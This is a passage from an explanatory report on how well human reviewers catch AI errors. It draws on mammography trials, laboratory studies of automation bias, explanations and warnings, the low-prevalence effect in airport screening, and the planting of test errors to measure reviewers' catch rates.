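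The two procedures also differed in ways that should make errors easier to catch in MASAI. Its readers searched the image before seeing any marks, and the marks only showed them where to look, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' readers were given a conclusion. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, as a marked spot is. Dratsch's readers also knew that no patient depended on their ratings.

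According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposes showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment didn't test these remedies. Accountability failed with professional pilots when Mosier and colleagues imposed it from outside.

A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real commercial AI. Ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This drop is at least as large as the one Alberdi and colleagues found with the older software on cancers it had left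 unmarked.

Incorrect AI marks harmed readers' accuracy much less. For the 14 women whom the AI had flagged incorrectly, specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so readers dismissed more of these false alarms. They recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, which suggests a higher threshold for recall. Since all the readers read the cases without AI first, some of this change may come from seeing them a second time.

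AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise AI makers to minimize missed cancers without adding more marks. A maker can't do both just by changing the software's threshold, so the algorithm has to improve. An accompanying editorial, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because experienced radiologists may not notice if a software update makes it worse.

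### When the AI is right and the panel disagrees

Radiologists can also reject an AI's correct warnings. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. If any of them flagged an examination, radiologists decided in a consensus meeting whether to recall the woman. Karin Dembrower and colleagues analyzed these decisions in *Radiology* in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

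| Who flagged the examination | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were over six times as likely to have cancer. It also recalled more women when two radiologists agreed than when one radiologist agreed with the AI, although cancer was ten times as common in the second group. This looks like under-reliance on the AI, and the researchers conclude that it may reduce the benefit of AI in screening.

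They also suggest that the AI may flag images in which the signs of cancer are less obvious to a radiologist, so the panel sees little reason to recall the woman even if it takes the AI seriously. The 22% applies only to the cases that convinced the panel, and cancer could be far rarer among the 95% it dismissed. Interval cancers in that group will show how many cancers the panel missed. Another test would be to hide from the panel whether a person or the AI raised each flag. The difference in recall should shrink if distrust is the cause and remain if the signs are fainter.

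The radiologists in Dratsch's study may have deferred to the AI because they saw its suggestion while forming their own judgment. In ScreenTrustCAD, when only the AI flagged a scan, the panel considered it after two radiologists had found nothing suspicious. The British readers fit both patterns, since they missed more cancers that the AI had not marked and dismissed more of its false alarms. Experienced readers may accept an AI's result more readily when it marks nothing than when it flags a possible cancer.

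### Where readers look

Eye tracking can show whether a reader who missed a cancer ever looked at it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists who read 150 examinations both with and without AI. Half of the examinations were from women with cancer.

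With the AI, radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, and spent longer on the area with the cancer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). Their total reading time hardly changed. They became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers call this narrower search more efficient. It is when the AI has marked the right place, but radiologists could miss a cancer that is somewhere else.

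Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That 6% drop seems too small to explain a catch rate that fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. If so, a design that only makes people look longer would not solve the problem.

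AI marks can lead readers to search more of an image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without simulated AI boxes. When the boxes were correct, the radiologists looked at more of the lungs than they did without them, and took about five seconds longer. Individual differences were large. In the 12 cases where a nodule had no box, one radiologist judged 8 correctly without the AI display and only 2 with it, while the other two did slightly better with it. Three readers are too few for firm conclusions, but averaging results across readers can hide one who has stopped checking.

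### Which cases people should see

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination. A designer could instead let the AI decide some cases alone, give others to people without AI advice, and give the rest to people with AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for dividing cases this way and tested it on fact-checking.

Their AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave each statement a probability x of being true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, of the statements with x = 0.7, 70% really were true. If the AI decides alone, its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then measured V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the AI's probability. The best choice for each statement gives an accuracy of

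max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. They could search the web and received a bonus for correct answers. When the AI was unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI, even though the screen showed its answer. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest.

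A second experiment tested this policy against others:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

People who reviewed everything with the AI's help did slightly worse than the AI alone. Routing did better than both and cut the time people spent by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases added almost nothing, since an uncertain prediction gives them little information.

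People did worse than the AI on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own judgment. When they said they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, taking about 40% less time at x = 1 than at x = 0.5, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier study of professional radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Underweighting the AI would fit the distrust explanation of ScreenTrustCAD.

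The best division of work changes as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that should go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. The new model alone would get 86.4% right, and the best routing would raise this only to 86.7%. Having people review every statement would lower it to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 were faults or ambiguities in the reference answers, so the 0.3-point gain from routing means little.

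The fact-checking rule needs changes before a hospital could use it, because it counts every mistake equally. Giving missed cancers more weight would send more of the AI's "probably healthy" cases to a person. The rule also gives people the cases where the AI is least certain, whereas MASAI assigned the most readers to the cases with the highest risk, even when the AI was nearly certain of cancer.

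Automating the confident cases means nobody catches the AI's errors among them. At x = 0.7, the AI is wrong about three statements in ten and still decides alone, because people would do worse. This is acceptable only while the AI's stated probabilities are accurate, and a model update or a change in the cases can make them inaccurate. An organization that routes by confidence should therefore keep sending a random sample of the confident cases to reviewers and compare the AI's error rate in that sample with the rate its probabilities imply.

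## Experiments on when and how AI advice is shown

MASAI changed several parts of the reading procedure at once, so nobody can tell how much of its success came from hiding the marks until the end. Laboratory experiments can change one feature of the screen at a time and include many AI errors, which are rare in a clinical trial. But most tested students or online workers on simplified tasks, and the best-known ones date from before 2025 and used simulated advice instead of advice from a language model.

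### Searching before the marks appear

Radiologists using the old mammography software were supposed to read the film before looking at its marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether this order catches more cancers. Twenty students learned to recognize a few cancers and then searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer, under each of two procedures. Red boxes, standing in for the software's marks, correctly highlighted 60 of the cancers. For another 20 the box was in the wrong place, and the last 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

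When the boxes appeared with the image, the students missed 29% of the cancers. When they had to answer first, then saw the boxes and could change their answer, they missed 21%. False alarms did not differ significantly. The gain came mainly from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When there was no box, the order made no significant difference.

But when students searched first, they missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the boxes were there from the start. Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" were more inclined to dismiss a box that contradicted them.

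Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose it correctly marks 90% of cancers, as ImageChecker did in an early evaluation. Searching first would then lose 5 points on nine cancers in ten, or 4.5 points overall. To make up for that, readers would have to catch 45 points more of the remaining tenth. In the experiment, the gain on cancers without a correct mark was at most about

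(8 + 0.6 × 5) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 28 points

where 8 is the overall gain and 0.6 × 5 the loss on the marked cancers. So a procedure that catches more of the AI's errors can still lower the number of cancers found, once the AI is good enough. A hospital might accept this if it wants its readers to be an independent safeguard, but it shouldn't expect both benefits.

The students took about 1.25 seconds for the first answer and half a second for the second, so they were not searching the image again after seeing the boxes. When they searched first, their overall ability to discriminate (d′) was no better, but their threshold was lower. Kunar calls this puzzling, because a lower threshold should also have produced more false alarms.

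An older objection to this order, which Alberdi and colleagues also raised, is that people who know help is coming may search less carefully. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which participants, before the marks appeared, looked at less of the image than people who had no software. Kunar's students still did better when they searched first than when they saw the boxes at once, but the experiment had no group without boxes, so it can't show whether their first search was as careful as an unaided one.

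In a companion experiment, students could choose after each answer whether to see the boxes. They looked at them on only 34% of the images, and hardly more often when there was a cancer (40%) than when there wasn't (35%), so they evidently couldn't tell when they needed help. They missed 32% of the cancers when the boxes were optional, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was much lower with optional boxes (17% against 30%).

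### Cognitive forcing

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three forms in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, made suggestions. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it.

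Taken together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate over-reliance, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. The benefit was smaller for reviewers who dislike such effort, who are probably the ones employers worry about most.

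A click-to-see button reduces over-reliance partly because people never see some of the advice. This can hurt their performance when the advice is good, as it did for Kunar's students. A delay gives people time to think but doesn't make them use it. Requiring an answer first records what the reviewer thought alone, but they can still change that answer after seeing the advice. Half of the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study judged every recording alone first, and the failing AI still lowered accuracy.

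Making doctors enter a message's urgency before they see an AI-drafted reply would be a mild form of cognitive forcing. They might tolerate one short judgment better than writing a full answer first, but results from a nutrition quiz are weak evidence of how doctors would behave after a hundred messages.

### Warnings

A warning is much easier to add than a new procedure. Researchers at Warwick tested two strengths of warning in 2023, again using mammograms and red boxes. In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and another 20 read that they were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups made the same errors.

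The second experiment used stronger language. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. When a box was in the wrong place, the people told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the other group, though wrong boxes still misled them somewhat. They did no worse when the box was right.

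Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancers in only one image in ten, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. The second result is more relevant to oversight, where errors are usually rare. The comparison also exaggerates the warning's benefit, because the researchers encouraged the other group to use the boxes and gave no group neutral instructions. In practice, a hospital that pays for detection software is unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it.

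*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings that an employer might really use. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells, which they had been told was the sign of a fictitious disease. A simulated AI suggested answers, which were wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always for samples with the same mixture of colors.

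| Participants | What they read about AI | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 198 online participants | General warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 243 online participants | The same general warning | 32% |
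| | No warning | 35% |
| | The same general warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

In the first experiment, students who read about the 20% error rate followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as those who read nothing. They made no more errors than the others on the remaining samples, so the message hadn't made them reject the AI's advice indiscriminately. The evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is weak, though, because the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

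The general warning seemed to help in the second experiment, but it made no clear difference to how people handled the AI's advice in the third, which used the same text and task. Such an inconsistent effect is a poor basis for a safeguard. The last row of the table is more striking. People without AI advice got these samples wrong only 4% of the time, so the correct answer was easy to tell from the colors, yet people who saw the advice failed to catch about a third of the AI's errors.

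Ignorance of the AI's errors doesn't explain this. In the third experiment, participants who noticed errors estimated that about 20% of the recommendations were wrong, slightly more than the true 17%. As with the students in Skitka's simulator, knowing the error rate wasn't enough for them to identify which recommendations to distrust.

The warning may have helped more after the AI was removed. After the experimenters switched the AI off, people who had used it without the warning still made its characteristic error 24% of the time, compared with 15% for people who had been warned and 6% for people who had never seen its advice. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never seen the advice. If reviewers can pick up an AI's mistakes as habits, asking them for an independent first answer becomes less useful the longer they have worked with the AI.

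The wording of the advice can also convey how fallible it is. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments, each with 36 to 39 students, that replaced the red boxes with a line of text beside the mammogram. The text read either "Cancer Present" or the more cautious "Cancer Likely". In two experiments, it appeared only for suspicious images. In the other two, the remaining images were also labelled, with either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The system was correct about two-thirds of the time.

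Students missed more cancers when every image had a verdict, and their false alarms did not change. An explicit all-clear was apparently more reassuring than silence, which readers using the old software had tended to take as a good sign. The cautious wording reduced the advice's effect on misses, but not the number of misses. Students missed the fewest cancers when the definite message appeared only on suspicious images, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing that version in clinics. However, each version was tested in a separate experiment with different students, and the researchers couldn't explain one of the "Cancer Likely" results: when that text appeared only on suspicious images, students missed more of the cancers it flagged than of those it didn't. The finding about verdicts on every image is safer to build on.

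Evidence on warnings about language models is limited and discouraging so far. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science Advances* in which people saw biased autocomplete suggestions while writing essays on contentious issues. Their attitudes shifted toward the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward prevented the shift. Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

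Longer training may not be enough either. In a randomized trial summarized by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. About 70% did. Physicians whose AI advice contained planted, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

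### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that showing people an AI's explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. In signal detection terms, explanations raised the threshold for objecting without helping participants tell good answers from bad ones, as many designers had hoped they would.

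*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI's mistakes. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A reasonably good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation, and the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant.

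Here the explanations were heat maps that showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, they highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis. Clinicians could in principle spot the error this way, but they had to know what a heat map means and realize that a model can rely on an irrelevant feature. About two-thirds of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reliably protect against wrong advice, but they did not find that explanations made people accept more of it, as Bansal and colleagues had.

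*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024) reports a field experiment at Harvard Business School in which Jacqueline Lane and colleagues had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 entries to a competition for solutions in global health. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw such recommendations with a written rationale. On objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the entry, the rationale did not significantly change how often they followed the AI's recommendations. On subjective criteria, such as an entry's quality, they followed the recommendations 12 percentage points more often when given a rationale. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

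Lane and colleagues couldn't count how much of that extra agreement was with wrong advice, because a subjective criterion has no answer key. The rationale may sometimes have persuaded people of something true. But if a fluent rationale persuades people most where they are least able to check it, its effect on their decisions is very weak evidence of whether it is correct.

### When explanations help

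Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a case where explanations did work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted route to it. A route to a wrong exit had to cross a wall somewhere, so people could find the error just by following the route.

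The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes but made no difference in easy ones, because people could quickly solve those themselves. Explanations that took more effort to understand worked less well, and offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the downside of just accepting the AI's answer. This is the same calculation as in the formula for when checking is worthwhile, p × h × L > c. A useful explanation lowers c, the effort of the check, or raises h, the chance that the check finds the error.

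Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) generalizes the point, arguing that explanations help people make better decisions than they or the AI could alone only to the extent that the explanations let them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the model arrived at its output. That can interest an engineer, but a person deciding whether to accept the output needs to know whether it is right.

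Their claim fits most of these results. The route through the maze is a proof that anyone can check, and it helped. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, highlighted words showed what had influenced the model, but people still had to read the review to know whether it was positive, which was the whole task. For the logic questions, the explanation was an argument for the AI's answer, and evaluating an argument can be as hard as solving the problem. In the Harvard study, the rationales had no effect where evaluators could check the entry themselves, but had a clear effect where there was nothing to check it against.

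The results on easy mazes show that verifiability isn't enough, because an explanation also has to make checking easier than it would be without one. Jabbour's heat maps are a harder case, because a machine learning specialist might have used them to discover that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but the clinicians mostly didn't. An explanation therefore has to be verifiable by the people who will do the job, in the time they have. A designer can test this by giving reviewers some wrong answers with explanations and measuring how many they catch and how long they take.

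A later experiment with language-model answers supports Fok and Weld. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a model's responses. Adding explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. They relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare the answer with, as the gauges did in Skitka's simulator. An inconsistency is a visible sign that something is wrong, like a route that crosses a wall.

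Designers can't rely on inconsistencies to reveal errors, because a better model will presumably write more coherent explanations for its wrong answers too. Sources are more likely to help, provided that the link leads to the exact passage and the passage can settle the question. A citation to a 90-page report looks just as reassuring but leaves nearly all of the checking to the reader. The same conditions apply to the step-by-step accounts that AI agents give of their own work.

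### The cost of saying no

On many screens, reviewers can accept the AI's output with one click but must do extra work to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects reviewers in *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. To reject a figure, half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

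Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of those seven had a wrong figure. Workers who had to type a correction were less willing to object because of the extra work, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones.

Beck and colleagues emphasize the accepted errors, which is the right emphasis for oversight. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement (68% against 66%), but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the workers. Accuracy may have held up because having to supply the right value discourages careless objections, or sends people back to the table, where they discover that the AI was right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see no harm in the requirement.

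Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. Another option is to have every reviewer type the figure they found in the table before seeing the AI's. Objecting would then take no more work than agreeing, and the step would also serve as cognitive forcing. The experiment didn't include either arrangement. Objecting takes even more work for the doctors with AI-drafted messages, because a doctor who rejects a draft has to write a reply.

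The kind of error mattered far more than the typing requirement:

| Error in the AI's figure | Workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Typo or invented digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Breaks a rule about which figures count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. For one further table, the AI's figure was correct, but people needed specialist knowledge that no button layout can supply to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the time they took did not help identify which figures were wrong.

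Two other changes had no clear effect. One was whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The other was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers, which may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate anyone. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find that money reduced over-reliance. However, among workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were skeptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones.

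Disagreeing can be hard even when it takes no extra work, because it means overruling someone who seems competent. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a colleague had assigned the score and others that an AI had. They then measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from the objective one.

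Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. When a score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if the teacher believed the score came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. Employers would probably choose people like these to oversee an AI system.

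Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more capable and more responsible. This explanation has weaker support than the main result because the researchers randomized the labels but not the teachers' opinions of the AI. Vicente and Matute found no clear difference between false positives and false negatives in their experiment with a fictitious disease, so the direction of an error doesn't always matter. Strictness may carry more authority in grading than in other tasks.

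The ScreenTrustCAD panel did the opposite, dismissing most of the warnings that came only from the AI. Both results are reasons to try hiding the source of a suggestion until the reviewer has judged it. In the Greek experiment, this would presumably have removed teachers' extra deference to the AI, since the scores themselves were identical. Teachers would still have left part of the error uncorrected, as they did when they thought a colleague had made it.

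### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

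How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks where people chose between given options, as reviewers do when they accept or reject an output, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

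Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. This doesn't contradict the maze experiments, because we would expect the same result if a few explanations make answers easier to check and many others only make them more persuasive. But it does mean that designers have no good reason to expect an improvement from adding an ordinary explanation to an ordinary decision aid.

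Nearly all of this evidence predates the wide use of language models, but the pattern held for Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers. They did better with GPT-4o's help than without it, but slightly worse than the model alone. As models improve, adding a person will lower average performance on more tasks.

Because the meta-analysis measures overall performance, it could easily miss a large change in catch rates. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a new screen doubles the catch rate from 40% to 80% without more false alarms, accuracy rises by only 0.8 percentage points, even though two-thirds fewer errors get through. Most laboratory experiments are far too small to detect such a small rise in accuracy.

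## Reviewers who wait for rare errors: airport screeners, exam proctors and tutors

AI errors are usually far more common in laboratory experiments than at work. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer whose AI fails once in a hundred outputs therefore has a harder job than the people in those experiments.

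In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner using simulated baggage X-rays, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

Experienced radiologists show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of examinations compared with the usual 0.3%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed only 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight by at least one.

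The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test, which may have changed how they worked. Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

### Ability or threshold

Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one (c) was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while the ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts in the threshold, a sign of publication bias, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

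The figures from the breast clinic are less clear-cut. Radiologists recalled 20% of the planted healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. The point estimates of c were 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, but d′ also differed (1.37 and 1.79). The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, so the lower d′ in the clinic is weak evidence that rarity made the radiologists worse at recognizing cancer.

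Some of the shift is sensible, because the best threshold for reporting a target rises as targets become rarer. Evans and colleagues say the response is usually wise, but doubt that it suits medical screening, where a miss can do so much harm.

People also have a second threshold, for how long they search before concluding that there is nothing to find. Someone who stops halfway through an AI-written report can miss an error without ever judging it. Some misses are accidental, because people may press the "nothing here" button too quickly after giving that response many times in a row. An undo button could let them correct these accidental misses, but it wouldn't help with the others.

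Reviewers are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of these rarest items may also have been harder to see. A reviewer who often meets invented citations in AI text may become good at finding them and still miss a dangerous error that turns up twice a year.

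### Why breaks don't solve it

The low-prevalence effect is easily confused with the decline of attention over a shift. In the classic experiments on that decline, people watch for brief signals and can't go back to one they missed during a lapse. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned this kind of monitoring. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a screening image stays on the display until the reader moves on. The same is true of an AI-written draft.

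The laboratory session in the breast study lasted about three hours, long enough for attention to lapse, yet readers caught more cancers than in the clinic. A break may restore attention without making errors more common. If catch rates fall during a long session with a coding agent, the cause could be lapsing attention or the rarity of errors.

Slowing people down doesn't stop them from missing rare targets either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether there was one, eliminated the effect, but it came back when they then had to decide whether that item was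 a target. An interface for reviewing AI text could ask reviewers to mark the most doubtful claim, which would make them look for one, but they might still be too reluctant to reject it.

One of the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried did work. In the middle of a search for rare targets, they gave people a burst of frequent ones, with feedback on each answer. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that airport screeners improved during such a burst and stayed better when banned objects became rare again. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the burst also increased false alarms.

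Feedback on every item may make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies that told people after each answer whether they were right, probably because being told hundreds of times that nothing was there taught them how rare targets were. The studies differed in other ways too, but this finding is a reason not to build a screen that tells reviewers they were right after every correct approval.

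### Threat image projection

Many countries require airports to spread false weapons through the working day. The method, called threat image projection, has four steps:

1. As a traveler's bag goes through the X-ray machine, software adds a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat to the image of the bag.
2. The screener examines the image without knowing whether it contains a test.
3. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test image.
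4. The system records the result for that screener.

In the United States, screeners who find less than a secret target percentage of these images in a month may have to take remedial training, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2016).

The evidence from real airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than those at airports without it, and said it made the work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the US performance data are classified.

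Becker and colleagues therefore tested the idea on students, who searched displays of the letter L for a T that appeared in 10% of them. The experimenters added 50 displays, each with a planted T and feedback, to 250 ordinary ones. This raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. In a version with two kinds of target, T and O, the catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the experimenters planted most often, but did not inspect more of the display.

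When every planted target was of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. Similarly, if a company plants only wrong dates in AI-written reports, its reviewers may get better at checking dates but not at noticing a missing warning.

Planting targets also seems to work mainly by making them appear more common, since it helped even without feedback. In the first experiment, it raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Evans and colleagues' planted cases raised the share with cancer only to about 1%, and radiologists still missed 30% of them. So a few planted errors can be enough to measure a catch rate, but improving it probably takes many more. Even then, planting may not be the best use of people's time, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen.

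If planting many errors leads reviewers to expect more errors than there are, they will object to correct output more often. If the planted errors share a recognizable sign, such as a change of style in the middle of a paragraph, reviewers may learn to spot that sign and score well without catching any more real errors.

Planted errors must not do damage when a reviewer misses them. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. If a reviewer approved an AI agent's planted command to delete files, the command would have to do nothing.

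### How many errors to plant

Suppose a manager wants to know one reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true catch rate is p, the number of planted errors needed is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.10²

| True catch rate | Planted errors needed | Outputs to review, if 1 in 50 has a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 4,850 |
| 70% | 81 | 4,050 |
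| 90% | 35 | 1,750 |

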